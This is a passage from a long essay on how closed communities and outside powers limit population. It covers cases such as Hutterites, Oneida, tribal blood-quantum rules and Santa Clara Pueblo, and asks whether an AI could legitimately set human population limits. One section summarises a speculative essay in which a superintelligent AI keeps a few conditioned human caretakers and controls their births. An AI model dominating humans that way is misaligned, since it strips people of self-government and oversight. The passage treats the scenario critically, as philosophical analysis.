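4. The two colonies divide the property and start growing again.

A Hutterite colony needs only a certain number of farm managers, mechanics and teachers. When it outgrows those jobs, young men have no responsible work and families start to form factions, so the ceiling on its size has little to do with food. Splitting the colony solves these problems but does not reduce births, so each colony stays within its limit while the Hutterite population as a whole keeps growing.

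By 1990 there were 31,521 Hutterites in about 356 colonies, averaging about 89 people each. If they kept growing at their average rate since 1950, about 3.3% a year, they would have more than 9,000 colonies by 2090, all of which would need farms. Hutterites can keep founding colonies only while others will sell them land. Hutterites in Russia ran short of land by about 1840, and the government moved them in 1842. In 1942 Alberta banned land sales to Hutterites, and from 1947 it restricted how much land a new colony could own and how close it could be to others. Until the province repealed the law in the 1970s, Hutterites there founded many of their new colonies in Saskatchewan and Montana instead. They did not immediately start having fewer children.

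Hutterite fertility eventually fell. Nonaka, Miura and Peter reported the decline in 1994 for the Dariusleut, one of the three branches. Research since then has found that women were marrying later and some were using birth control, though no colony is known to have set a limit on births. If higher land prices delayed new colonies, and therefore marriages, the decline would be an example of self-regulation, like late marriage in Törbel. But better access to doctors and more contact with other Canadians and Americans could also explain it.

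### Communes that approved births

The Oneida Community in New York State controlled births directly. The preacher John Humphrey Noyes founded it in 1848 and taught that all its adults were married to one another. The community expected men to avoid ejaculation during sex. In its first two decades it seems to have had no more than about two births a year among 200 to 300 people. In a community of 250, that would be 8 births per thousand people a year, enough to replace the dead only if people lived to 125 on average. Oneida kept up its numbers by admitting new members.

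In 1869 Noyes began a breeding programme at Oneida that he called stirpiculture. More than fifty young women signed a statement putting themselves at his disposal, and couples needed the leaders' approval to have a child. For about fifteen months in 1875–76 a formal committee reviewed applications, and it reportedly refused nine of 51. Members had 58 children during the programme, which ended in 1879, and births roughly tripled. The programme's aim was to choose the right parents, and it could have made the community either larger or smaller.

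Noyes, who had the most influence over who became a parent, fathered nine of the 58 children. Children grew up in a communal nursery and often had little contact with their fathers. Noyes's son Pierrepont remembered him as a remote, almost divine figure and loved another man in the community as a father. Outsiders had long objected to Oneida's sexual arrangements, and many younger members wanted ordinary marriages. Noyes fled to Canada in June 1879, fearing arrest, and the community gave up group marriage two months later. In 1881 it became a company, which later became famous for silverware.

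Twin Oaks, a secular commune founded in rural Virginia in 1967, has about a hundred people. Its members pool their income and share the work of making hammocks and tofu. By members' accounts, it caps its population, keeps a waiting list and asks members to get the community's agreement before having a child. When the waiting list grew long in the early 1990s, Twin Oaks helped to found another commune, Acorn, a few miles away. This voluntary fission also depended on buying land.

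Members of Twin Oaks share their income, which gives them a reason to want a say in one another's pregnancies. Everyone contributes money and childcare for a new child, so parents have less reason to have fewer children than on Tikopia, where parents mostly divided their own orchards among their children. Moravec's pension from birth would have the same effect.

A member of Twin Oaks who had a child without the commune's approval could, at worst, lose her place there. She would still be an American citizen, with access to schools, hospitals and jobs outside. This makes the rule less harsh than it would be in a place that nobody could leave.

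### What a closed reserve could copy

All these groups depended on a larger society. The Carthusians and Shakers recruited people raised by others, Oneida and Twin Oaks took in adults and let them leave, and the Hutterites bought their neighbours' farms. A reserve that held all remaining humans would have no one outside to recruit and nowhere to send the people it refused, so its population could change only through births and deaths.

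If there were several reserves, moving people between them would only even out the numbers, as transfers between Shaker villages did. Moravec's scheme has an outlet, since people who go beyond the human bounds must leave for space, but a reserve that relied on it to limit its numbers would need some of its people to stop being human.

Splitting into new colonies inside a closed reserve would let small groups govern themselves but would not add land. The communal Hutterites grew nineteenfold between 1880 and 1950. On a fixed territory, that growth would have left each person with about a nineteenth as much land, however many colonies they formed.

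Celibate communities could still help keep a reserve's population level, as long as other people there had enough children. If couples raise *k* children to adulthood on average, the population stays level only when a fraction 1 − 2/*k* of each generation has no children. This is a fifth with two and a half children per couple and a third with three. At the Hutterites' peak fertility, it would be seven in nine, assuming nine children in each family grew up. The Shakers could not persuade most of the children they raised to stay celibate, even when the children had known no other life.

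## What an outside power can decide

An outside power could shape the numbers of a closed reserve in several ways. Four powers are easy to run together:

- guarding the border, which means deciding who may enter, leave or take land
- fixing the total, which means setting a ceiling
- defining membership, which means deciding who counts as one of the people the land or income is for
- controlling births, which means deciding who may have children, when and how many

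A community may hold only some of these. On Tikopia, the mission changed the rules on marriage and births, and the colonial government discouraged voyages, but neither set a total population or decided who was a Tikopian.

Control over one matter can also give control over another. Whoever hands out a fixed ration limits the population without counting anyone. A community that cannot control births can still limit its membership by refusing to enrol some children.

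### A guarded island

North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman Islands, covers about 60 square kilometres and belongs to hunter-gatherers who drive off almost everyone who lands. India made it a tribal reserve under a 1956 regulation, and patrols keep boats several kilometres away. Officials visited for years to leave coconuts and other gifts on the beaches. In 1991 some islanders took coconuts directly from the visitors, but India ended the visits later in the decade. In 2018 islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there. The police arrested the fishermen and gave up trying to recover his body.

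India has no policy on the size of the Sentinelese population and no reliable count of it. Census officials counted 15 people from a boat in 2011, and common estimates run from about 50 to 200. No outsider knows whether the islanders space their births, kill some infants or lose many children to illness, so their case is not evidence for or against self-regulation. It does show that a very large state can guard a small people's border without using the other three powers.

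Guarding the border affects population size anyway, mainly by keeping out disease. Britain set up a penal colony in the Andamans in 1858, when the Great Andamanese, a group of peoples on the larger islands, probably numbered several thousand. Infections and killings had reduced them to about twenty by the 1960s. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Vidal Portman, took six Sentinelese to the colony. The two adults soon died, and he sent the four children home with presents.

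This protection lasts only while India wants it to. On Great Nicobar, in the same territory, the government has approved a port, an airport and a town that planners expect to bring in several hundred thousand people. The island now has about 8,000 inhabitants, including a few hundred Shompen, most of whom avoid outsiders. The Sentinelese defend their beaches with arrows, which can keep out fishermen and missionaries but would not stop the Indian navy.

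### A fixed number of families

An outside power can fix the total number of families, as the Habsburg emperor Charles VI did in 1726 when he limited Jewish families to 8,541 in Bohemia and 5,106 in Moravia. Each legal family held a numbered place, which only one son, normally the eldest, could inherit and so marry. His brothers had to stay single, emigrate or buy a vacant place. The laws lasted until the revolutions of 1848.

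The effect on younger sons was much like that of a full valley with no spare farms, but the number of places was limited because the emperor wanted fewer Jews, not because of what the land could feed. Jewish communities governed themselves in many things, keeping their own religious courts and largely deciding who was a Jew, but the state controlled the number of households.

Many younger sons married in religious ceremonies that the state did not recognise, and officials treated their children as illegitimate. The Jewish population kept growing despite the ceiling on families. To cap the total, the state would have had to control births as well, but it could only deny the extra children a legal place.

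### Membership by fractions of ancestry

An outside power can also affect a people's numbers by shaping the rule for who belongs. Many Native American tribes define membership by blood quantum, the fraction of a person's ancestry that comes from the tribe. A child's fraction is the average of the parents' fractions. Suppose a tribe requires one-quarter, and a woman with four tribal grandparents marries an outsider. Her children have one-half. If her descendants keep marrying outsiders, her grandchildren have one-quarter and still qualify, but her great-grandchildren have one-eighth and do not, even if the family has never left the reservation.

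The fractions come partly from the federal government. Between 1887 and 1934 the United States broke up tribal land into private allotments and used blood quantum to decide who was eligible for them. In La Nación's *Crow Legislature rejects bill to expand enrollment*, the attorney for the Crow Tribe in Montana says federal agents made serious errors, sometimes giving children of the same parents different fractions. Native News Online's *Minnesota Chippewa Tribe votes to remove blood quantum from enrollment requirements* reports that after 1934 the government required one-quarter Indian ancestry for its services.

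Many of the 575 federally recognised tribes now use blood quantum themselves, according to ICT's *Tribal IDs for Descendants in the Age of Trump’s ICE* (2026). Some of the largest, such as the Cherokee Nation, use lineal descent, which admits anyone who can trace an ancestor on an earlier roll (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2022). A descendant without the required blood quantum usually cannot vote in tribal elections or get a tribal identity card, which some Native people have wanted as protection during recent immigration raids.

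### The Minnesota Chippewa Tribe

The Minnesota Chippewa Tribe is a federation of six Ojibwe bands in northern Minnesota. Star Tribune's *Minnesota Chippewa Tribe citizens vote to remove blood requirement for membership* dates the tribe's one-quarter blood requirement to 1961 and traces the blood fractions to federal rolls of 1941. Worried that its membership roll was shrinking, the tribe commissioned population projections from Wilder Research, a Minnesota research organisation.

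*Minnesota Chippewa Tribe Population Projections Methodology Report* (MartinRogers and Gillaspy, 2014) starts with the ages and sexes of the tribe's 41,110 members in 2013 and applies death and birth rates in five-year steps. It puts fertility at 2.54 births per woman, well above replacement. But a survey of members indicated that only 48.6% of the children of member mothers had the one-quarter tribal blood required for membership. Multiplying the two gives 1.235 new members per woman, too few to keep the roll from shrinking.

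| Rule for membership | Members at the end of the century |
|---|---|
| One-quarter from the tribe (current rule) | 8,993 |
| One-quarter, counting all Chippewa or Ojibwe ancestry | 10,625, or 19,934 if everyone newly eligible enrolled at once |
| One-quarter, counting ancestry from any recognised tribe or Canadian First Nation | 12,141, or 20,063 on the same assumption |
| One-eighth from the tribe | Roughly level, or somewhat lower, after an early rise |
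| Any descendant of people on the 1941 roll | About 120,000 to more than 200,000 |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because it uses national birth figures, which start at 1.345 births per woman and recover to 2.05 in the higher projection. At 1.345 births, the one-quarter rule would add 0.65 members per woman.

The projection for the current rule has two other weaknesses. It holds the eligible share at 48.6% for the whole century, although the average fraction would keep falling as members married outsiders, so the decline looks too slow. It also counts children through member mothers, and so seems to miss eligible children whose fathers are members and whose mothers are not, which makes the decline look too fast. The tribe had 40,913 members in April 2022, according to Native News Online. That is about 200 fewer than in 2013, whereas the projection implied a loss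 of about 1,200. The roll may still have included some members who had died, and most of the projected fall comes after 2030 anyway.

In July 2022 the tribe held an advisory referendum. According to MPR News' *Chippewa Tribe members vote to eliminate blood quantum* (2022), 64% of nearly 7,800 voters wanted to drop the requirement, and 57% wanted each band to set its own rules. Fewer than a quarter of about 32,500 eligible members took part. Supporters wanted children who grew up in the culture to belong to the tribe. Opponents feared that more members would leave less housing money for each person and shrink the per-person casino payments some bands make. Members of Twin Oaks similarly defend their shares of a limited income when they ask for a say in one another's pregnancies.

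The vote changed nothing by itself. At the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe's *Tribal Executive Committee Special Meeting* (2021), the tribe's lawyer had already explained that a referendum would gauge members' opinions, while a Secretarial Election, run by the US Department of the Interior, can amend the tribe's constitution. The tribe's executive committee requested a Secretarial Election around mid-2023 to let the bands count all Chippewa ancestry. Eighteen months later, at the tribe's *Tribal Executive Committee Special Meeting* (2024), Leonard Fineday, an officer of the Leech Lake band, said the department's Bureau of Indian Affairs was holding up the request.

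Leech Lake then found a way around this in the constitution's wording. The constitution requires "Minnesota Chippewa Indian blood", while the tribe's enrolment ordinance used "Minnesota Chippewa Tribe Indian blood". Without the word "Tribe", a band could also count ancestry from Red Lake, a separate Ojibwe nation in Minnesota. In January 2025 the committee voted 9–2 to let each band choose whether to count Red Lake ancestry (Minnesota Chippewa Tribe, *Tribal Executive Committee Regular Meeting*, 2025).

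The change can do little to stop the decline. Even if Chippewa ancestry from anywhere in the United States and Canada is counted, the projections end with fewer than 20,000 members.

Both votes against came from the Mille Lacs band. Its chief executive, Virgil Wind, had argued a month earlier that extra members at Leech Lake would eventually increase membership in the other bands, as people from different bands had children together. His colleague Sheldon Boyd supported Leech Lake's right to decide, but objected that a band should not need approval from the federation, which he saw as a created organisation, not a tribe. Boyd therefore treated the federation itself as an outside power. The case has at least three levels: the band, the federation and the federal government, each able to delay the one below it.

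Tribes don't always loosen their ancestry rules when they can. In October 2026 the Crow Tribe's legislature rejected a bill that would have counted every living member as having full Crow ancestry, which would have made thousands of descendants more likely to qualify. The chairman warned that the tribe could eventually cease to exist as a political body. The bill needed no constitutional vote, and its sponsors mentioned no need for federal permission, so Crow lawmakers kept the one-quarter standard by their own decision. Mabie (2026), in *Blood quantum, lineal descent and beyond*, notes that enrolment also influences federal funding for tribal programmes, so members have to guess whether enrolling more people would bring in more money than it cost.

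MPR News (2023) reported an early projection for the Red Lake Nation that spread the enrolment of newly eligible descendants over ten to fifteen years to avoid overloading its infrastructure. A reserve that widened its membership would also have to decide how quickly to enrol new members.

### A mother against her Pueblo

In 1939 Santa Clara Pueblo, a Tewa community in northern New Mexico, adopted a rule that made the children of its men members even if the mother was an outsider, but excluded the children of women who married outsiders. Julia Martinez, a member, married a Navajo man two years later and brought up their children at Santa Clara. The children spoke Tewa and took part in the Pueblo's life, but they could not vote there or hold secular office. When she died, they would have no right to stay on the land or inherit her house.

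Marriages to outsiders had become common, and the federal appeals court that heard the case found that the rule came more from economics and practical worries about land than from tradition. The rule works like a limit on claimants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are members, 30 of each marry outsiders, and every couple has three children. The 70 couples inside the Pueblo have 210 children, the men who married out have 90, and the women who married out have 90. If all the children are members, the next generation has 390 members. Under the 1939 rule it has 300, because the rule excludes the children of women who married out, though the number of births is the same.

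Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribal governments to give people equal protection of their laws. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to one, without deciding whether the Pueblo's membership rule was fair. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that Congress had wanted both to protect individuals and to strengthen tribal self-government. Congress had provided only one federal remedy, habeas corpus, for people a tribe had detained. Other complaints had to go to tribal institutions. Marshall added that a tribe's right to define its membership had long been recognised as "central to its existence as an independent political community".

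Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that a right is worth little if a person must seek a remedy from the body accused of violating it. The strongest reply is that a federal court able to strike down one membership rule could strike down others, and tribes had good reason to distrust federal ideas about who was an Indian. Both arguments are sound, but the court could not satisfy both. By declining to act, it protected the Pueblo's power from outsiders and left Martinez with no remedy except persuading the Pueblo. According to later accounts, members voted in 2012 to open membership to the children of women who had married out.

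Courts cannot always stay out of a community's affairs, because sometimes the dispute is over who belongs to it. Foretek (2026), in *DC Circ. Lets 1929 Census Descendants Join Miwok Vote*, reports that a federal appeals court has let descendants of people on a 1929 census help decide the constitution of the California Valley Miwok Tribe. A rival faction wanted a smaller group to decide, in a dispute that was decades old and tied to state gaming money. Whichever way the court ruled, an outside power would have chosen the electorate of a self-governing community.

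Federal doctors had power over births. In 1976 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found that the Indian Health Service had sterilised 3,406 women in four of its twelve areas over about three and a half years. Consent forms did not meet the rules, and some of the women were under 21 despite a moratorium on sterilising people that young. The investigators did not interview the women, so they could not say how many had really agreed. The service set no limit on the number of Native Americans, and tribes kept their power over membership throughout.

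### Who would hold the powers in a world of machines

Debates about the far future include two answers to runaway population growth. In one, a single world power imposes population control on everybody. In the other, defensive technology becomes so strong that nations, communities and perhaps even families can limit their own numbers and keep out invaders and migrants. The second looks like a world of self-chosen limits, but it depends on secure borders, since a community that restrains its growth gains nothing if a more numerous neighbour can move in.

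The economist Robin Hanson doubts that secure borders are enough. They might keep people well off inside communities that limit their populations, but the typical person in the world would still be poor if most people lived elsewhere. According to the AI Alignment Forum, he has also suggested that if people could upload their minds to computers, copying would be so cheap that the population would grow faster than production and wages would fall to subsistence. A single world power would not have this problem, because nobody would live outside its rules. But if it made a mistake or cared little for its subjects, they would have nowhere else to go.

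The people of a human reserve could set their own population ceiling, as in a secure community, but they could not hold off a superintelligence. They would depend on its restraint, as the Sentinelese depend on that of a stronger neighbour.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) deals with what happens when nobody limits births and newcomers can draw on a shared fund. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the argument:

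1. People, digital copies of human brains or other AI systems receive resources from a common pool when they are born or created.
2. The kinds that reproduce most come to dominate, like the one growing group in a shrinking reserve, and numbers rise until resources run short.
3. If parents must instead provide for their offspring from their own property, the argument no longer goes through, because each extra child reduces what its own family has.

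Moravec's pension from birth is a common pool of this kind. Requiring parents to provide for their children instead would hurt children whose parents have nothing to give them. A community could reduce this harm by helping poor families, but generous help would become another common pool.

Moving into space would only postpone the need to limit population. One participant in the reading group pointed out that the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. Bostrom returned to the subject in *Deep Utopia* (2024), in which lasting plenty depends on limiting population growth, possibly through coordination across a whole civilisation.

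Digital minds would also make membership harder to define. Another participant listed three common beliefs: everyone should have a vote, almost everyone should be free to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election. A society cannot keep all three if a rich person can pay for a million copies of a mind. A third participant expected people to avoid the conflict by denying that digital minds are persons. That would be like Santa Clara's 1939 rule on a far larger scale, since the newcomers would exist and work in the society without counting as members.

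Ownership could set the total population without any rule about people. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, models humans and machines as two populations. Each grows when its members receive more than their upkeep and shrinks when they receive less. In his simplest example, output is *Y* = *T*^α (*aH* + *bM*)^(1 − α). Here *T* is land and anything else in fixed supply, *H* and *M* are the numbers of humans and machines, *a* and *b* are their productivity, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of *T*.

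As machines become more productive, human wages fall towards zero, and so does the human population unless one of three conditions holds. Humans may keep all the property, so that machines receive only their upkeep. Machines may have no use for the resources needed to produce human goods. Or human labour may be essential to something machines need.

To illustrate the link with reserves, suppose human labour is worth nothing and the rent from all the land would keep 400,000 people alive. If humans receive a quarter of the rent, their population settles at 100,000, all at subsistence, because people in this model multiply until nothing is left over. An outside power could therefore set the human population by setting the human share of the rent, without regulating births. If the inhabitants limited themselves to 25,000, each would have four times the minimum. On these assumptions, the outside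 power sets the inhabitants' total income, and their standard of living depends on how far they limit their own numbers. Real populations have often had fewer children as they grew richer, which the model leaves out.

*Living with AGI* (funnyfranco, 2025), an essay on a forum about effective altruism, gives the AI all four powers. A superintelligent system keeps a few humans as caretakers in case a disaster disables its own machinery, which would meet Korinek's third condition. It keeps their numbers small to save resources and reduce the risk of revolt, and conditions them to be content. Children are the most likely cause of conflict in this scenario. The system might let people reproduce on merit, alter them so that they did not want children, or decide that humans were too much trouble to keep. funnyfranco calls the essay highly speculative and agrees that it is "a little weak", because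 it assumes that humans survive, a premise funnyfranco does not accept. Its best point is that a limit on births may be the hardest rule for contented people to accept.

The Scottish novelist Iain Banks imagined the opposite arrangement in his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), which describes the society where many of his novels take place. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats, and people live for three and a half to four centuries. There are hardly any laws, and people who behave badly get fewer invitations to parties or find sarcastic articles about themselves on the network. Citizens can change sex and control their own fertility, and they generally have few children, often bearing one and fathering another. If everybody did so, each generation would replace itself.

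In Banks's Culture novels, the Minds could enforce any population ceiling, but custom makes this unnecessary. Banks could stipulate that the custom held because he was writing fiction, though the arrangement is appealing. He also gave the Culture room to build new habitats, so it never has to deal with a growing minority that ignores the custom on a fixed share of land.

The table shows who holds each power in these cases. Entries for the imagined cases are based on what each proposal states or clearly implies.

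| Case | Border | Total | Membership | Births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Sentinel Island | India, and the islanders against small parties | No outside limit; nothing known about an inside one | The islanders | The islanders |
| Jews of Bohemia and Moravia, 1726–1848 | The Habsburg state | The state, as a number of families | Largely the Jewish communities | Couples, but the state denied most younger sons a legal marriage |
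| Minnesota Chippewa Tribe | No closed border | No limit | The tribe and its bands, but amending the constitution takes a federal election | Couples, with federal doctors sterilising some Native women in the 1970s |
| Santa Clara Pueblo | The Pueblo, within US law | No limit | The Pueblo, and federal courts will not hear a challenge like Martinez's | Couples, with the same federal role |
| Single world power | The world power | The world power | The world power | The world power |
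| Secure communities | Each community | Each community | Each community | Each community |
| Bostrom's common pool | Not specified | No limit except the size of the pool | Whoever decides which minds may draw on it | Parents, or whoever makes copies |
| Korinek's economy | Whoever enforces property rights | Whoever sets the human share of the rent | Not specified | Parents |
| funnyfranco's caretakers | The AI | The AI | The AI | The AI |
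| Banks's Culture | Open | No limit | Open | Citizens, guided by custom |

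## Whether a self-chosen limit is more legitimate

Legitimacy here means the right to make a rule and enforce it, which is different from having the power to do so. Charles VI could cap the number of Jewish families in Bohemia because he had officials and soldiers, but that power did not give the families a duty to obey him.

A rule can be good even if its maker had no right to impose it. A limit of two children per couple might suit a crowded reserve very well, yet be imposed by someone without that right. Philosophers disagree about how far a rule's merit can be separated from its maker's right to impose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls held that just institutions are always legitimate, although legitimate ones may be unjust. Others think a state can impose a perfectly just order in the wrong way and so have no right to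 impose it. There is little point in asking who should set a sensible limit unless a sensible limit can come from the wrong source.

Sociologists often follow Max Weber in using "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that their rulers have a right to rule. That belief may help a limit last, but it can be mistaken, and a clever ruler can mislead people into holding it.

The case for self-chosen limits has four premises:

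1. Whoever limits births owes a justification to the people the limit binds.
2. When people make a rule for themselves, it has a justification that an outsider's rule lacks.
3. The people whom a self-chosen limit binds are the ones who make it.
4. The people whom an AI power's limit binds do not make it.

If all four are true, a self-chosen limit has a justification that a limit set by an AI lacks, and is more legitimate to that extent. An outsider might still have other justifications, such as knowing more, and these might outweigh it.

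Few people would dispute the first premise. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a state must provide security and the conditions for cooperation, and must also justify how it provides them. If the authorities forbid a woman to have a child, she can surely ask why. Nobody owes the people of Tikopia a justification for the size of their island, because nobody decided it. But a superintelligence that left humans a small ration would have decided the size of that ration, so it would owe them a justification even if it made no rule about births.

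### Makers and takers

Most people now agree that colonised peoples had a right to independence. The political philosopher Anna Stilz's explanation of that right, in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), is the best support for the claim that self-made rules have a special justification.

Colonial rule was wrong partly because colonial governments ruled terribly. In Leopold's Congo, where officials took families hostage to make men collect rubber, up to half the inhabitants died. But this cannot explain what would be wrong with a colonial government that ruled well. After 1919 the League of Nations made some colonial powers report each year on how they treated their subjects, and it investigated abuses. Stilz thinks that even if these reforms had worked, the subjects would still have had a complaint, because people are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who benefit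 from them.

Giving the subjects a vote would not fully answer the complaint. She imagines that France overthrew Libya's ruler in 2011, annexed the country, governed it justly and gave every Libyan the same rights as a French citizen. A joint referendum might approve the annexation, since the French would outnumber the Libyans. The annexation would still be wrong, because the Libyans would have had no separate say. Ireland elected members to the British parliament for more than a century, and most people still think it was entitled to leave.

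An AI power that invited humans into a common assembly would be in France's position. If digital minds had votes, they could copy themselves to get a majority of any size. They might argue that human numbers affect them, since humans use land and energy that machines could use. This argument appeals to the all-affected principle, which Stilz defines in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* as the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in it. She doubts the principle. Applied to a reserve, it would give a say over human births to every machine that could use the land for something else, which is one reason to doubt it.

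On her account, a people has a claim to govern itself if its institutions protect basic rights and most members willingly support them. Support that comes from fear or indoctrination doesn't count. She compares this with hiring in a university department. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to appoint, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even in favor of the candidate she preferred. By the same reasoning, people who wanted a two-child rule would have a complaint against an AI that imposed one before they had decided.

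Not everyone cares about self-government. Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to a government with his relationship to a life insurance company. Stilz concedes that if most people felt as he did, the objections to a benign empire would be much weaker. Nobody knows how many residents of a reserve would feel this way after generations of good government by machines. If nearly all of them did, her argument would give them little reason to object to a population limit set by an AI.

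### The doorkeeper

Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) supports the same premise in a different way. Isaiah Berlin had described a free choice as one in which every door is open, including doors a person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds the condition that nobody else has the power to close them. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he acts only with the master's permission. Pettit calls this kind of freedom non-domination, and it depends on what others could do to a person at will as well as on what they actually do.

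The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* applies the idea to a colony that its rulers mostly ignore. The colonists rebel and set up their own government, which passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom only meant being left alone, independence would have made them less free, which seems wrong. So a reserve's inhabitants could be freer under a strict population limit they set themselves than under an AI that had never set one.

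The two arguments give different results when the AI is much stronger than the humans. On Stilz's account, the inhabitants could really set their own ceiling as long as the AI stayed out of the decision. On Pettit's, if the AI could cancel the ceiling at will, even a unanimous human vote would take effect only with its permission. His argument gives the clearest support to self-chosen limits in a reserve that no AI could overrule, and a tolerant superintelligence would not leave that kind of reserve.

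### A wiser outsider

The strongest objection to the second premise comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) examines how subjecting one's will to someone else's can be justified. He had earlier argued that an authority is legitimate when it serves its subjects by helping them follow reasons they already have. If someone would follow those reasons better by obeying an authority than by relying on her own judgement, she normally ought to obey, and the order replaces her own weighing of the reasons it covers. This test does not require the authority to be one of the people it governs.

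An AI might pass the test:

1. People in a reserve already have good reason to avoid famine.
2. Acting separately, they might fail to. One more child hardly changes a couple's share of the land, and hunger can come with little warning, as in Puleston and colleagues' model.
3. An AI could forecast the shortage a century ahead and set a ceiling that prevented it.
4. Each person would therefore do better, by his or her own reasons, by obeying the ceiling.

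But an assembly of humans could also solve the problem of couples acting separately. Raz's test compares obeying an authority with following one's own judgement. If obeying either the AI or the assembly would be better than that, both pass, and the test gives people no clear way to choose between them. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues more generally that the test fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. A defender of the AI would have to show that it would do better than the assembly by enough to outweigh the inhabitants' interest in making their own rules.

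Raz set a further condition, which excludes matters that are better for people to decide for themselves. *The Service Conception* calls it the independence condition. Most people would rather choose their own spouse than have an expert choose a better one, and many would also want to decide for themselves whether to have children. The total population is a less private matter because it affects everyone's share. The condition therefore protects a couple's decision about having children more than it protects an assembly's right to set the total.

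Much of the question also has no correct answer for an AI to know. Suppose a reserve could feed either a million people with a hectare each or two million with half a hectare each. An AI could calculate the harvests exactly and still have no better claim than the inhabitants to say which is preferable. Its expertise would settle the question only if the inhabitants had already agreed on what they wanted, or if every option but one led to famine.

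Finally, people would have to know that the AI was serving them. Adriana Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that, for Raz, people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. She thinks this condition creates problems for his theory. It would also create problems for an AI, because people whom machines could steer as easily as Moravec expected could not trust their own impression that the machines meant well.

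Colonial governments also claimed to serve the peoples they ruled. The American occupiers of the Philippines, for example, spoke of Filipinos' prosperity and happiness. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't refute the case for an AI that really could forecast famine when its subjects could not. Raz's objection shows that people should believe such an AI about harvests and might have a duty to obey it in an emergency. It doesn't show that the AI should decide the size of the population in ordinary times.

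### People who paid and did not decide

The third premise is the weakest. On Tikopia, family heads made most of the decisions, while younger sons, women and infants bore most of the burden. The rules came from islanders rather than foreigners, but some islanders had almost no say in them. Members of a self-governing group who live under its rules without an equal say in them are an internal minority, even if they outnumber the people who decide.

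Some unequal rules even out over a lifetime. If elders decide and the young wait to marry, the young eventually become elders. On Tikopia, younger sons had no prospect of becoming family heads unless their elder brothers died, and no woman became one with age. A rule that always burdens the same people needs a better justification than one that burdens everyone in turn.

Even a fair vote might not make a limit on births legitimate for women. In a population of constant size in which everyone lives to 80, people over 45 make up 56% of the adults, and few of them will have more children. A majority could therefore pass a strict limit that would barely restrict its supporters, while the women of childbearing age, whom it would restrict most, would be a minority of the electorate.

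Later generations live under a rule made before they were born, but this need not make it illegitimate. Locke thought that each person's own consent mattered, and Stilz requires continuing support rather than an original agreement. But later generations must be able to repeal the rule, and long lives would make this much harder. Suppose an assembly adopts a ceiling and the population stays constant. If everyone lives to 80, people born after the vote become a majority of adults after 49 years. If everyone lives to 1,000, this takes 509 years. Until then, the people who had chosen the ceiling, many of whom already had children, could outvote those still hoping to have some.

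Newborns cannot help make rules, so the legitimacy of a limit kept by infanticide depends on whether the community protected them, not on whether they chose it. Stilz holds that political cooperation is reasonable to value only if it protects each member's personal security and subsistence. If newborns count as members, no vote, however fair, gives a community the right to limit its numbers by infanticide. Pettit's account helps less here because he defines a free society mainly by the status of its adult, able-minded, fairly permanent residents. Preventing conception is easier to defend because no child exists to be harmed.

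It is also unclear how large the group must be for a limit to count as its own. Suppose ten tribes share a reserve. If each sets its own number, nobody has chosen the total, and one growing tribe can overwhelm the rest. If the reserve's assembly sets the total, a tribe that voted against it may see the assembly as an outside power, much as Sheldon Boyd of the Mille Lacs band saw the Minnesota Chippewa federation. Stilz would take the tribe's complaint seriously, because she thinks a territorially concentrated group that persistently fails to identify with its state has some claim to its own institutions, though other people's interests may outweigh that claim. On a fixed share of land, those interests would often outweigh it, because a tribe that left the agreement and kept growing would be taking land from the others.

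### Keeping outsiders out and members in line

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes between two group rights a minority may want, protection from the larger society's decisions and the power to restrict its own members. He generally supports external protections and opposes internal restrictions on basic liberties. Quebec's restrictions on English, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are meant to protect the group's culture by limiting what non-members may do.

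*Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (Kymlicka, 1998) explains why individual rights alone do not protect a minority. Without violating any member's civil or political rights, a state can encourage settlers to move into the minority's homeland, redraw boundaries, reduce the local government's powers or impose its own language. An AI could likewise respect every human's rights while moving the reserve's border or settling new digital citizens inside it. Humans would therefore have a strong claim to control the border and the membership rule.

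A birth limit is a different matter, because it restricts the group's own members. A community's right to keep outsiders from settling on its land does not include a right to tell its women how many children to have. Santa Clara Pueblo's rule is hard to classify because it kept outsiders' families from acquiring claims on the land by disadvantaging the Pueblo's own women. An assembly in a reserve might similarly defend a population ceiling as protection, arguing that the AI would shrink a reserve that grew too crowded. If the threat were real, the AI would be partly responsible for the restriction. But leaders could also invent or exaggerate such a threat to keep their own people obedient.

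Susan Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, describes "a real tension" between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged or endangered cultures. A reviewer in Times Higher Education summarizes her case more bluntly, saying that group rights strengthen the group's elite and leave women subordinate. She argued that many of the rules cultures care about most concern sex, marriage and reproduction, so giving a group power over its own customs often means giving its leading men power over women. In most of the communities where people limited births, self-rule did give leading men this power.

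Okin also argued that young women in particular need a voice in negotiations over group rights, because older women often help to enforce the rules. The Siraya priestesses who ended younger women's pregnancies are an example. Including women on a council would therefore not be enough if they were all past childbearing age. An assembly could require a birth limit to win a majority of adults under 45 as well as a majority overall. This would make limits harder to pass, and some necessary ones might fail, but the people bound by a limit that passed would have had a real part in making it.

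### Where nobody can leave

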